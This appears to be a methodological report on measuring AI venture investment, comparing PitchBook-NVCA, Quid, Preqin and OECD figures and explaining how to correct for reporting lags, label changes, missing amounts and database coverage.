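An analyst with no time to build a table can still avoid the worst error by comparing figures of the same age, such as the first published figure, or first print, for each year. NVCA's 2026 yearbook instead compared 15,352 US deals for 2025 with 15,250 for 2024 and described the count as "basically stagnant, up less than 1 percent", although the 2024 figure already included a year of additions.

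The 2025 yearbook's first published count for 2024 was 14,320 deals, so growth between the first published counts for 2024 and 2025 was 7.2 percent. By June 2026, PitchBook-NVCA counted 15,407 deals for 2024 and 16,348 for 2025, a rise of 6.1 percent. Comparing the first published counts gave a result much closer to that figure, although the count for 2025 may still have included some estimated deals.

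The rule is a short form of the chain-ladder method. With a single pair of vintages, the chain-ladder correction multiplies the new year's count by the old year's revision factor. That factor cancels when the corrected count is divided by the old year's revised count to calculate growth. For seed deals in 2025, both methods give growth of 9 percent.

Stanford HAI's AI Index follows the rule, whether or not by design. It reports 3,499 newly funded AI companies worldwide in 2025, up 70.8 percent. Dividing 3,499 by 1.708 gives 2,049 for 2024, which is the number that the Index published a year earlier. If an analyst downloaded a fresh count for 2024 and set it against the published 3,499, growth would appear to shrink:

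growth = 3,499 ÷ (2,049 × revision factor) − 1

| Revision to 2024 only | Companies in 2024 | Apparent growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,049 | 71% |
| +6.5%, as for all US deals | 2,182 | 60% |
| +19%, as for US seed deals | 2,436 | 44% |

The size of the revision to the Index's figures is unknown because the Index uses Quid rather than PitchBook. It probably lies between the two factors in the table, since the Index leaves out companies that have raised $1.5 million or less. If later data raise both years' figures by the same percentage, growth stays at 70.8 percent.

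The rule fails when the AI label changes between vintages, as it did at PitchBook. Multiplying the AI shares in the 2025 yearbook by its deal counts gives about 4,140 US AI deals for 2024. A year later NVCA reported 5,278, or 27 percent more. PitchBook must have applied the AI label to many more of the companies already in its records. Late reports can't explain most of the increase, because the count of AI deals for 2022 also rose by about a quarter while the count of all deals for that year rose by 1 percent.

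Growth in US AI deals from 2024 to 2025 therefore depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prints, with the AI label changed in between | 4,140 | 5,793 | 40% |
| Both from the 2026 yearbook, uncorrected | 5,278 | 5,793 | 10% |
| Both under the newer label, with PitchBook's allowance for late deals | 5,278 | 6,580 | 25% |

The last row is the most defensible. It takes the AI share of deals for both years from one vintage, so both years use the same label, and corrects the newer year with a factor estimated from all deals, whether or not they are labeled AI.

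## Adding up the money

Late reports change dollar totals much less than they change counts. With money, the choice of source matters more. The table compares the most quoted totals for AI investment in 2025, in billions of US dollars.

| Source and data | What it covers | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, from Preqin | Venture capital | 258.7 | 194 | 13.9 |
| Stanford HAI, from Quid | Private investment, including private equity | 344.7 | 285.9 | 12.4 |
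| PitchBook-NVCA, from PitchBook | Venture capital in US firms | | 222.1 | |

PitchBook also counted $512 billion of venture capital worldwide in all industries, and more than half went to AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Its world total for AI is therefore above $256 billion and could be close to the OECD's.

Quid's world total is $86 billion higher than Preqin's, and its US total is $92 billion higher. Its total for the rest of the world is therefore lower, at $58.8 billion against Preqin's $64.7 billion. The three unidentified UK deals in the OECD's data, worth $6.7 billion, are enough to explain that gap. Without them, the two totals are within $1 billion of each other, although differences between countries may cancel out. Whatever makes Quid's world total so much larger mainly affects American firms.

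Stanford HAI also publishes a wider figure of $581.7 billion, which it calls corporate investment. This figure is the sum of private investment, acquisitions ($214.4 billion), minority stakes and public offerings. The money from an acquisition goes to the company's previous owners, so this figure is a poor measure of what AI firms have to spend.

### Why the US totals differ

Deal types explain part of the gap, because Stanford HAI also counts private equity. PitchBook-NVCA includes rounds that combine debt and equity but leaves out pure loans.

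Quid's US figure for AI equals 84 percent of the US venture capital that PitchBook recorded across all industries in 2025. PitchBook labeled only 65 percent of that total as AI. Quid must therefore count a lot of money that PitchBook either does not treat as venture capital or does not label as AI.

Size cut-offs have little effect on funding totals, even when they remove many firms from a count, as Stanford HAI's $1.5 million minimum does. NVCA lists 727 US pre-seed deals with known amounts for 2025, averaging $1.2 million. Removing all of them would cut the US total by less than $0.9 billion, or 0.3 percent.

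The sums could depend heavily on when a database adds a funding round and what date it assigns. The OECD used Preqin data last updated on 1 January 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, PitchBook counted 11 US rounds of $1 billion or more, worth $37.4 billion in total. If Preqin had not yet entered some of these rounds, or had dated them to 2026, the OECD's US figure would be too low by billions of dollars.

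None of these publications lists all of its deals, so outsiders can't work out exactly how much of the gap each cause explains. Someone with access to both Quid and Preqin could explain most of the gap by comparing the 50 largest US rounds in each.

### Has AI funding doubled since 2021?

The same sources also disagree about growth:

| AI investment, billions of dollars | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Change, 2021 to 2025 |
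|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD/Preqin, world | 257.3 | 123.6 | 258.7 | +1% |
| Stanford HAI/Quid, world | 145.4 | 104.3 | 344.7 | +137% |
| PitchBook-NVCA, United States | 109.4 | 66.2 | 222.1 | +103% |

According to the OECD, AI investment has only just recovered from its fall after 2021. The other two series show it more than doubling. The main difference is in 2021, when the OECD's total was $112 billion above Stanford HAI's, even though the OECD covers fewer types of deal.

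A broad AI label could explain this. In the OECD's data, mobility and autonomous vehicles received more AI investment than any other industry from 2012 to 2022, at $147.4 billion. Transport firms raised very large rounds in those years, and a round counts in full if the firm has the AI label. The OECD warns that Preqin adds deals retroactively, which raises the totals for older years more than for recent ones. A forecaster extending a trend from 2021 should therefore check the largest 2021 deals by hand before choosing a series.

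### A total, an AI total and a share that do not match

NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), a web summary of the printed yearbook, shows three figures for 2025 together: $320 billion of US venture capital, $222 billion of it for AI, and an AI share of 65.4 percent. But the shares work out like this:

222.1 ÷ 320.0 = 69.4 percent

222.1 ÷ 339.4 = 65.4 percent

The second total is the one PitchBook-NVCA first published, in January 2026. NVCA took the AI total and the share from that release and the overall total from a later one.

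The fall in the overall total came from mega deals, meaning rounds of more than $100 million. The yearbook's appendix has 482 of them, worth $236.6 billion, while its main text has 487, worth $214.8 billion. Between the two downloads, PitchBook cut the total value of mega deals by $21.8 billion, although their number rose, and added about $2.4 billion in smaller deals, for a net fall of $19.4 billion. NVCA doesn't say which rounds changed.

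AI firms' share of the newer total would be 63 percent if all the money that PitchBook removed had gone to them, and 69 percent if none of it had. Either way, AI firms received about two-thirds, so the mistake looks harmless.

It matters more for the rest of the market. NVCA subtracts $222 billion from $320 billion and reports about $98 billion for all other industries in 2025, which seems to be a 6 percent fall from $104.6 billion in 2024. The January vintage, which has matching figures for both years, shows a 12 percent rise to $117.3 billion.

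The web summary also misstates the 2020 figure for AI as $34 billion, while the appendix gives $45.7 billion, and it swaps the totals for the late and venture-growth stages. Figures for a dataset should come from an appendix table, with all parts of a ratio taken from the same version of the data.

### Generative AI and OpenAI's $40 billion

Quid and Preqin differ most on generative AI, meaning systems that produce output such as text, images and code. Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion for 2025 and the OECD reports $35.3 billion. This $135.6 billion difference is larger than the difference between their totals for all AI, so much of the money that Quid counts as generative AI must be in the OECD's total under another heading.

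The OECD's figure is too small to include all of OpenAI's $40 billion round, which Stanford HAI's timeline dates to March 2025. Neither the OECD's brief nor *Preqin data* gives the round's tag or date, but other figures narrow the possibilities.

The brief says that its category for IT infrastructure and hosting includes investment in model developers "such as Anthropic, Mistral and X.AI". Hosting received $109.3 billion in 2025, up from $47.4 billion. A firm can be in the hosting category and still have the generative AI tag, because the industry and the tag are separate fields. But these announced rounds show that the OECD can't have tagged all of the large developers:

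| Firm | Announced rounds in 2025, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 and 15 |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | 0.9 and 2.3 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2.0 |
| Mistral | About 2.0 |
| Total | About 35.2 |

If the OECD had tagged all four firms and Preqin had recorded these rounds in full, only $0.1 billion would be left for all other generative AI firms combined. Stanford HAI counted 311 newly funded ones in 2025. The OECD must have missed at least some of the big developers, probably including OpenAI. A literal search for the OECD's term "chat gpt" would miss a description that mentions "ChatGPT", without the space.

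Preqin may also have a different date or size for OpenAI's round. The OECD's five largest AI deals of 2025 add up to nearly $63 billion, but OpenAI's round and Anthropic's two add up to $68 billion. Preqin must have left out at least one of these three rounds, recorded it at a lower value or dated it to another year. PitchBook has the same problem. NVCA credits OpenAI, CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks with a combined total of nearly $60 billion in 2025, less than the announced rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

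Payment in stages is one possible cause. PitchBook-NVCA notes that many of the largest rounds come in tranches or include earlier commitments. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 included $15 billion that investors had already promised. One vendor may record the whole amount when the round is announced, while another records each payment when it arrives. A third may record both the earlier promise and the full round, counting the $15 billion twice.

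The OECD's $35.3 billion is therefore best read as funding for firms whose descriptions match a list of terms, rather than as an estimate of what generative AI developers raised.

### The United States and China

According to Stanford HAI, US private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025. The OECD's figures give a ratio of 14 to 1. Most of the difference comes from the US figures. Replacing Preqin's US figure with Quid's, while keeping China's the same, raises the ratio from 14 to almost 21.

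The ratio also changes quickly from year to year. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply about $110 billion for the United States and $9.4 billion for China in 2024, or 12 to 1. A few very large American funding rounds nearly doubled the ratio the next year. For generative AI alone, the 2025 ratio was 111 to 1, with $163.6 billion against $1.5 billion. China still produced 30 notable models that year, so outside investment is a poor guide to how many models a country's laboratories can build.

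Counting by the investors' country gives a ratio of 7 to 1 in the OECD's data, or $124 billion to $17.2 billion. The OECD splits each deal equally among the countries of its investors. If nine American funds and one Chinese fund put $10 billion into a firm, the OECD credits each country with $5 billion, however much the Chinese fund paid. Another $36 billion has no known investor country.

These comparisons leave out much of the Chinese state's money. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that government guidance funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI firms. The AI investment averages $7.7 billion a year over those 24 years. Adding this average to Quid's $12.4 billion for China gives $20.1 billion and reduces the US lead to 14 to 1.

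The sum may count some money twice, because when a guidance fund joins private investors in a round, a database may record the whole round, including the state's part. The overlap can be at most about $110 billion, the total of Quid's figures for private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2023. Even if guidance funds had supplied all of it, $74 billion of the estimated $184 billion would still be missing from Quid, or $3.1 billion a year.

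An average over 24 years is also a poor stand-in for 2025. If the funds made nearly all their AI investments in the last ten years of the period, the average is $18.4 billion a year. The table shows how each assumption changes the ratio:

| Added to China's 2025 figure | US lead, Quid | US lead, Preqin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| $3.1 billion (largest possible overlap with Quid) | 18 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
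| $7.7 billion (no overlap, 24-year average) | 14 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| $18.4 billion (no overlap, ten-year average) | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

All the estimates put the United States far ahead, but the size of the lead varies by a factor of four. The estimate ends in 2023, so it leaves out newer programmes, such as the $138 billion state venture fund that China announced in March 2025. The table adds no public money on the US side, although federal agencies give research grants to small firms.

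The guidance-fund estimate is better added to a total over many years than to a single year's figure. From 2013 to 2025, Quid counts $757.3 billion for the United States and $131.8 billion for China, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Adding the estimated $74 billion to $184 billion to China's total lowers the ratio to between 3.7 and 2.4 to 1. A report on each country's accumulated stock of AI firms should use this longer period, while a report on current spending has to use the yearly figures and give the range.

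### Deals without an amount

Some announcements name the investors but not the amount. In Quid's data for 2025, 324 of 5,505 private AI investments have no disclosed amount. Stanford HAI's total counts these as zero, and its average of $66.5 million is that total divided by the other 5,181.

An analyst can fill the gaps in several ways:

| Amount assumed for each undisclosed deal | Added to the $344.7 billion total |
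|---|---|
| $5 million, the median AI deal in the OECD's data | $1.6 billion |
| $7.1 million, the average US deal under $100 million | $2.3 billion |
| $66.5 million, the average in Quid's data | $21.5 billion |

The low estimates are more realistic. Billion-dollar rounds seldom stay secret, so the undisclosed deals are probably much smaller than the average, which a few giant rounds push up. The OECD fills missing values with a median in some of its online data, but leaves undisclosed deals out of its figures on deal size. This is one reason its website and brief can differ.

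Missing amounts hardly affect growth in Quid's data, because the share of deals without an amount was 5.9 percent in both 2024 and 2025. They are much more common in PitchBook's data. PitchBook-NVCA gives a total of $222.1 billion and an average of $56.9 million for US AI deals in 2025, which implies about 3,900 deals, but PitchBook counted 5,793. If the average covers only deals with a known amount, about a third of the deals have no amount.

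Using PitchBook's median of $5.9 million for each of those 1,890 deals would add $11 billion to the US total. Using the average would add $108 billion, increasing the total by almost half. So when a published total includes estimates for missing amounts, the estimation method can affect the total more than the data do.

### A few very large rounds

The five largest deals in the OECD's data made up about a quarter of all AI venture capital in 2025, and mega deals made up 73 percent. The mean deal was $35.8 million and the median was $5 million.

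US venture funding has since become more concentrated. In the first quarter of 2026, five deals accounted for $195.6 billion, or 73 percent of US venture capital, according to PitchBook-NVCA. OpenAI's $122 billion round was larger than all US venture investment in AI in 2024. If a vendor dates such a round to April instead of March, a different quarter can set the record.

Most other companies saw much less change. US deals under $100 million, in all industries, came to about $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which is almost the same pace. Late reports will raise the newer figure a little. Total US venture capital went from $319 billion in 2025 to $413 billion in the first half of 2026. These figures don't show that start-ups in general find it easier to raise money, though a minister who reads that venture funding has more than doubled could easily conclude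 that.

NVCA makes a similar split for 2025, but calls the mega deals a "$215 billion AI overlay" on a $105 billion market. This overstates AI's share of the largest rounds and understates its share of the rest, since NVCA's own chart shows $180 billion in AI mega deals and $42 billion in smaller AI deals.

Claims about concentration need the same arithmetic checks as totals. PitchBook-NVCA wrote that half of the deal value in 2025 went to 0.05 percent of deals. With 16,709 deals, that would be eight deals totaling $170 billion. But NVCA reports that the top ten companies received only 30 percent of the year's total, or about $96 billion. The likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, since 0.5 percent would be about 84 deals averaging $2 billion.

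### Suppliers' money and debt

Some investors in AI firms are also their suppliers. For example, a cloud company invests in a model developer, which commits much of the money to buying computing from the same cloud company. The cloud company records an investment and later sales. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30 percent of US AI deal value in 2025 involved some version of this arrangement, which would be about $67 billion.

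That figure is an upper limit on the value of such deals. The amount that returned to the suppliers is smaller, because a round can include other investors and the developer also pays salaries and other bills.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the company's computing services. The developer does receive the computing, so the full $10 billion belongs in a total of what AI firms raised. But an analyst who adds AI funding to cloud revenue to measure the size of the industry would count the $10 billion investment as $18 billion. The deal is also weaker evidence of outside investors' confidence than $10 billion from a pension fund, since the cloud company gets sales in return.

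If the dataset has a column marking rounds in which a supplier invested, the analyst can report totals with and without those rounds. Existing figures on corporate investors are too broad for this purpose. NVCA states that corporate venture capital put 82 percent of its dollars into AI. That percentage is $151.3 billion in AI rounds divided by $184.6 billion in all rounds, and both totals count the full value of rounds with at least one corporate investor. If Nvidia puts $100 million into a $5 billion round, the whole $5 billion counts.

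Adding PitchBook-NVCA's totals for venture capital and venture debt can also count loans twice, because both include rounds that combine loans and shares. For a round with $1 billion in shares and $2 billion in loans, the sum would include the $2 billion twice. Loans are common for firms that buy chips and build data centres, because lenders can claim the equipment if the firm fails to pay.

NVCA lists CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, among the five companies that raised the most venture capital in 2025, although it went public in March of that year. An analyst should check whether CoreWeave's total includes loans or money raised after it went public.

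### Choosing between counts, medians and totals

Even within one vintage of one database, US venture investment in AI grew at very different rates from 2024 to 2025, depending on the measure:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | $108.6 billion | $222.1 billion | +105% |
| Average deal | $30.1 million | $56.9 million | +89% |
| Median deal | $4.1 million | $5.9 million | +44% |
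| Number of deals, before correction for late reports | 5,278 | 5,793 | +10% |

Counts work well for questions about how many firms investors are backing, such as whether a new tax credit has helped start-ups. They need a stable AI label and a correction for late reports, but one giant round can't distort them.

A median describes the size of deal a typical firm can expect. It is the best choice for comparing conditions between countries or stages, provided each group has enough deals with known amounts. Medians also change between data releases as deals reported late are added. PitchBook-NVCA put the median US Series B round of 2025 at $33.8 million in January 2026 and at $30 million in June, and revised the median for seed rounds from $3.8 million to $3.5 million.

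Totals are the right measure of how much money is available for expensive work such as training large models. Since most of that money goes to a few firms, a list of the ten largest rounds, with dates, investors and any debt, is often more useful than the total. A published total should come with a second that excludes the five largest deals. For 2025, this would reduce the OECD's figure from $258.7 billion to about $196 billion.

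Averages are seldom a good way to summarize funding rounds. Few AI firms raise close to the average of $56.9 million in a round, and a single $40 billion round would add about $10 million to that average.

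## Estimating how much the databases miss

These counts, medians and totals describe only the firms and deals that a database contains. An analyst can estimate what it leaves out by looking up each entry from an independent list of real firms or deals, or by comparing two databases and using their overlap to estimate how many firms neither one holds. Looking up a list takes more work but is more reliable.

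### Checking databases against real contracts

To test a database's coverage of private deals, an analyst needs a list of deals that didn't come from a database, and such lists are hard to find.

*How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2002) compares VentureXpert and VentureSource with the closing documents for 143 funding rounds. Thirteen venture capital firms supplied the documents, and most of the rounds took place from 1996 to 1998. A database record counted as a match if it named the same investor, gave an amount and had a date within four months of the actual one.

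| | Contracts | VentureXpert | VentureSource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 143 | 124 (87%) | 116 (81%) |
| Money committed | $1,142 million | $801 million (70%) | $889 million (78%) |

VentureXpert recorded more of the rounds than VentureSource but less of the money. When investors agreed to pay in stages, VentureXpert tended to record only the first payment, while VentureSource tended to record the whole commitment. Recording whole commitments can hide missing rounds. VentureSource's total was slightly higher than the $859 million the companies received when the rounds closed, even though it left out 27 rounds.

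That test did not include most of today's vendors. *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases* (Retterath and Braun) compared eight databases with verified records of 339 rounds in 108 mostly European companies. VentureSource, PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage. Larger rounds were more likely to appear, and their records were more likely to include an amount and a valuation. A funding total can therefore miss a small AI firm's round because the database omits the round or lists it without an amount.

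A database can also list a firm without its full history. Kaplan and Lerner describe a comparison of 449 firms that were in both VentureXpert and VentureSource, in which VentureXpert had about 40 percent more funding rounds. The researchers who made it also had an investor's own records for two venture funds. Most of the investments in those records that were missing from VentureSource had failed, which adds to the problem of unrecorded closures.

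This does not necessarily contradict the 2002 study, which found that neither database favoured companies that later went public. Most surviving companies never go public, so a database can omit failed companies without favouring companies that go public. Two funds are also a small sample.

### Choosing a fair test list

A test list can be incomplete, but it has to contain real firms of the right kind. The factors that put a firm on the list should also be unrelated to those that get a firm into the database.

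Launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products, are the wrong kind of list for estimating how many start-ups a database misses. Ihlamur and colleagues looked for the launches in an April 2026 copy of Crunchbase with 374,150 companies. About 80 percent of the launches with live websites had no Crunchbase record. This is not the share of start-ups that Crunchbase misses, because many launches, such as hobby projects and new features of existing products, are not companies, and one company can launch several times.

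The matching rule also required a launch's web address to be the same as the one in Crunchbase, so a company that launched a product on a separate site would appear to be missing. Looser matching would have caused other errors. Before the researchers excluded 50 shared platforms, their method had matched 886 launches to HugeDomains, which sells web addresses. Because of those exclusions, products hosted on platforms such as GitHub and Apple's app store can't match anything.

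Checking a sample of the unmatched launches by hand would turn the 80 percent into an estimate of Crunchbase's coverage. As an invented example, suppose that no company launches more than once, that 200 of 1,000 launches match, and that an analyst checks 100 of the other 800. Of those 100, 60 are not companies, 25 are in Crunchbase under another address and 15 are missing. At the same rates, the 800 would include 480 that are not companies, 200 that are in Crunchbase and 120 that are missing. The 1,000 launches would then include 520 companies, and Crunchbase would have 400 of them, or 77 percent, even though only 20 percent of launches matched.

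Regulatory filings, by contrast, can overstate a database's coverage. WRDS, a data service of the Wharton business school, offers researchers a searchable dataset of Form D notices. But vendors build records from these notices, so a test based on them would show high coverage even if a vendor missed most rounds that have no filing.

For Europe, researchers at the European Investment Fund (EIF) have used data that the trade association Invest Europe collects directly from venture capital firms. This source depends less on press coverage than commercial databases do, but it still leaves out companies without venture capital, and the same investors may also send their data to commercial vendors.

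### The CSET experiment on Chinese firms

A list of AI firms can test labels as well as coverage. Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, built one from Chinese web pages for CSET. They worked with Amplyfi, a company that makes text-analysis software, in these steps:

1. They collected 235,000 Chinese-language documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020. About 110,000 came from 36Kr, a technology and finance news site, and the rest from web searches on AI and investment.
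2. One language model picked out more than 700,000 apparent names of organisations.
3. Another model read the sentences that contained both a name and an AI keyword, and judged whether the organisation was involved in AI. This left about 30,000 names.
4. The team selected 3,156 names that seemed likely to belong to organisations with meaningful AI activity. Chinese-speaking reviewers found that 888 were separate companies. Many of the others were products, subsidiaries or alternative names.
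5. The reviewers looked up each company in Crunchbase and PEData, the Chinese database of funds and deals. They noted whether it had an AI label or an AI term in its description.

| Of the 888 companies | Crunchbase | PEData | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the database | 768 | 786 | 857 (97%) | 697 |
| With an AI label or description | 134 | 140 | 184 (21%) | 90 |

The numbers in the last column follow from the others. For example, 768 + 786 − 857 = 697.

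The databases had nearly all the companies but did not mark most of them as AI firms. Buying both databases instead of Crunchbase alone would have raised the number of marked firms only from 134 to 184.

The team then picked 40 of the 704 unmarked companies at random and checked them by hand. It found meaningful AI activity at 28 of them, or 70 percent. If that share holds for all 704, the list contains

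184 + 0.70 × 704 ≈ 677 AI firms

Recall is then 184 ÷ 677, or 27 percent. Because the check covered only 40 firms, the number of AI firms could be from about 580 to 780, and recall from 24 to 32 percent. The calculation also assumes that all 184 marked firms do real AI work, since the team hand-checked only unmarked ones.

Some of the unmarked companies were large and had many products. BAIC BJEV, which makes electric cars, had developed its own AI system for vehicles. The search company Sogou had built a synthetic news presenter with the state news agency Xinhua, and the electronics maker Changhong sold televisions with voice control. A vendor that describes Changhong as a television maker isn't wrong, but the failure to mark Yunmu AI is harder to excuse, because the company's main business was using deep learning to analyse video.

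The 27 percent recall estimate therefore depends on a broad definition, under which a television with voice control is enough for a company to count. If an analyst counted only AI specialists and found six among the 40 companies, that would imply about 106 unmarked specialists. Recall would then be 63 percent if all 184 marked firms were specialists. Arnold and colleagues did not publish a separate count of specialists, so anyone who needs a narrower definition has to repeat the check.

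The 97 percent coverage figure is probably too high for Chinese AI firms in general. The companies checked came mainly from news and web pages about technology and investment, and vendors build profiles from the same kind of material. A small firm in Chengdu that sells inspection software to local factories and has never been in the news had little chance of appearing in either the web text or the databases.

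Neither a keyword search nor a language model reading the database's descriptions could reliably identify the 704 companies, because those descriptions contained no AI term. To find them, an analyst would need other text, such as job adverts or the company websites that Quid searches.

Recall has probably risen since 2021, because many companies have added AI to their descriptions and PitchBook has applied its AI label more widely. Arnold and colleagues expected large gaps in US data too, but they tested only Chinese firms.

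An analyst with a current estimate of recall can correct a national count. Suppose 1,000 Chinese firms have an AI label in at least one of the two databases, and a hand audit shows that 80 percent of them really build AI. Using CSET's recall of 0.27, the corrected count is 1,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.27, or about 3,000 firms. The range for recall alone puts the count between 2,500 and 3,300.

### Estimating the gap from two overlapping lists

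Capture–recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals. For example, they might catch 100 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back, then later catch 80 fish and find that 20 have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the pond, which would make the total about 400.

Two databases can take the place of the two catches. Let N be the unknown number of real firms, A the number in one database, B the number in the other and M the number in both. The second database holds a share B ÷ N of all firms. If a firm's presence in one database has no effect on its chance of being in the other, the second database also holds that share of the first one's firms:

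M ÷ A = B ÷ N, so N = A × B ÷ M

CSET's data can test the formula, because the true number of companies on the list is known to be 888. For presence in Crunchbase and PEData, the formula gives

768 × 786 ÷ 697 ≈ 866

The formula estimated a total of 866 companies, only 2.5 percent below the real total of 888, mainly because the two databases together already held 857 of them. It estimated that nine companies were missing from both databases, when the real number was 31.

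For the AI labels, the formula fails badly:

134 × 140 ÷ 90 ≈ 208

The hand check implies about 677. The formula puts the number of AI firms that neither vendor marked at 24, while the hand check puts it at nearly 500.

The two databases tend to miss the same firms. PEData marked 90 of the 134 firms that Crunchbase marked as AI firms, or 67 percent. Of the other 543 AI firms implied by the hand check, it marked only 50, or 9 percent. Both vendors easily recognise a start-up that sells facial recognition, and both are likely to overlook a carmaker's AI work.

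The counts would be the same if there were 208 obvious AI firms, with each vendor marking about two-thirds of them, and another 469 that neither vendor ever marked. In that case, the formula gives only the number of firms the vendors can recognise, however many others exist. When two databases miss the same kinds of firms, the result is best read as a minimum.

Missed matches push the estimate up. Crunchbase stores Chinese companies in English and PEData stores them in Chinese, so a company may have two names that don't look alike. If the CSET reviewers had failed to match one in ten of the companies present in both databases, the overlap would have dropped from 697 to 627 and the estimate would have risen from 866 to about 960. Companies wrongly labeled as AI also raise the estimate, because they lengthen each list but seldom appear in both.

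The estimate can also be too high when the databases specialise. Crunchbase is stronger on the United States and Dealroom on Europe. Suppose each region has 1,000 AI firms, and each database covers 80 percent of the firms in its stronger region and 40 percent in the other:

| | Crunchbase | Dealroom | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 400 | 320 | 1,000 |
| Europe | 400 | 800 | 320 | 1,000 |
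| Both regions together | 1,200 | 1,200 | 640 | 2,250 |

The combined estimate is 12.5 percent too high, but separate estimates for each region are correct. Splitting firms into groups also helps when both vendors favour large firms, if the analyst can tell which group each firm belongs to. Splitting would not have fixed the labels in CSET's data unless the analyst could already separate the specialists from the companies with many products.

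An analyst can't tell from two lists alone whether both miss the same firms. A third list from a different kind of source can show this, as the web text did in the CSET study. Without one, the analyst can still hand-check 50 firms that neither database marks as AI, which would have exposed the error in the figure of 208.

### Correcting for uneven coverage

If a database misses the same share of firms everywhere, its totals are too low but comparisons are still fair. Coverage is usually uneven, however. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that VentureXpert included 98.4 percent of financing rounds in California companies and 89.5 percent of rounds elsewhere. According to Ihlamur and colleagues, Crunchbase is more complete for US companies with institutional investors than for foreign companies, companies that grow without outside money, and those funded by individuals.

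The usual correction, called reweighting, divides the recorded number in each group by that group's coverage. VentureXpert put 41 percent of US venture investments from 1996 to 1999 in California. For every 1,000 recorded investments, the correction gives

- California: 410 ÷ 0.984 ≈ 417
- elsewhere: 590 ÷ 0.895 ≈ 659

California's share falls from 41 to 39 percent. The corrected total of 1,076 is less reliable than the share, because both coverage rates come from a statistical model and are higher than the 87 percent of rounds that the economists found in VentureXpert. The rates describe the difference between the regions better than they describe how much the database misses overall.

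A small difference in coverage can reverse a close ranking. Quid lists 172 newly funded AI companies in the UK and 161 in China, but the UK is actually ahead only if Quid's coverage of Chinese companies is at least 94 percent as good as its coverage of British ones (161 ÷ 172 = 0.94). VentureXpert's coverage outside California was only 91 percent as good as its coverage inside the state, even though all those companies were in one country and reported in one language.

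Language seems to have mattered less than size or fame in CSET's data. The English-language Crunchbase had 86 percent of the Chinese companies, and the Chinese-language PEData had 89 percent. Their shares of firms with an AI label or description were also almost the same, at 15 and 16 percent. But companies that 36Kr writes about are the most likely to have attracted foreign attention, so the gap between the databases may be larger for little-known companies.

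Size affects counts much more than money. In this invented example, the analyst has measured coverage for three sizes of funding round:

| Size of round | Coverage | Recorded rounds | Corrected rounds | Recorded money | Corrected money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 60% | 300 | 500 | $150 million | $250 million |
| $1 million to $10 million | 80% | 400 | 500 | $1,600 million | $2,000 million |
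| Over $10 million | 95% | 190 | 200 | $7,600 million | $8,000 million |
| Total | | 890 | 1,200 | $9,350 million | $10,250 million |

The correction raises the number of rounds by 35 percent and the total amount raised by 10 percent. It therefore matters much more for estimating how many young AI firms find investors than for estimating how much they raise.

The groups should be few and broad, because each needs its own test. If the 60 percent coverage estimate for the smallest rounds came from a list of 50 deals, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent, and the corrected number of small rounds anywhere from about 410 to 650. Reweighting can't help with groups that a database leaves out entirely. If it has no firms that fund themselves from sales, there is nothing to scale up, and the analyst should say that the count excludes them.

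Coverage also changes over time, and better coverage can look like growth in the number of firms. In a comment on a study of agricultural start-ups, the economist Michael Ewens pointed out that the number of firms raising capital rose around 2007, the year PitchBook opened, and asked whether the rise was real or came from better coverage. If a database's coverage improves from 60 to 75 percent, the recorded number of firms grows by 25 percent even if the real number stays the same.

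IO+'s *OECD launches startup database tracking 4.5 million companies* (2026) reports that start-ups outside North America and Europe make up roughly 30 percent of the OECD's collection, and that their numbers are growing faster. Some of that growth may come from Crunchbase and Dealroom improving their coverage of those countries. According to *The OECD Start‑ups Database*, the OECD checked the collection's coverage against national and international datasets. Checking a trend requires doing this separately for each period.

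If an analyst tests a database against a list of deals from 2025, some of the missing deals are only late and will appear in the next year or two. Correcting for both reporting lag and the coverage measured this way would count the late deals twice. A test list of deals that are at least three years old mostly avoids this. The analyst can then apply the lag correction to the newest years and the coverage correction to all years.

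## Checking company data against models, computing power and staff

Corrections for coverage add deals missing from a database, but they can't add the money a company spends on its own research, which involves no deal. Google, Meta and Alibaba pay for most of their AI work this way, so counting them requires evidence that doesn't depend on outside investors, such as the models a company releases, the chips it uses and the researchers it employs.

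### Spending that never becomes a deal

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) in 2025, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*. Fortune (2026) reports the same figure, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) gives more than $150 billion for Google in 2025, but the company's own accounts are the better source. Stanford HAI's figure may be a projection assigned to the wrong year, since the chart beside it runs to 2026, for which Alphabet projected spending of $175 to $185 billion.

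Capex is a loose measure of AI spending. Alphabet's servers handle web searches, advertising and cloud customers' work as well as training Google DeepMind's models. Capex also leaves out salaries, and Alphabet named pay for AI staff as one reason its research spending rose 42 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

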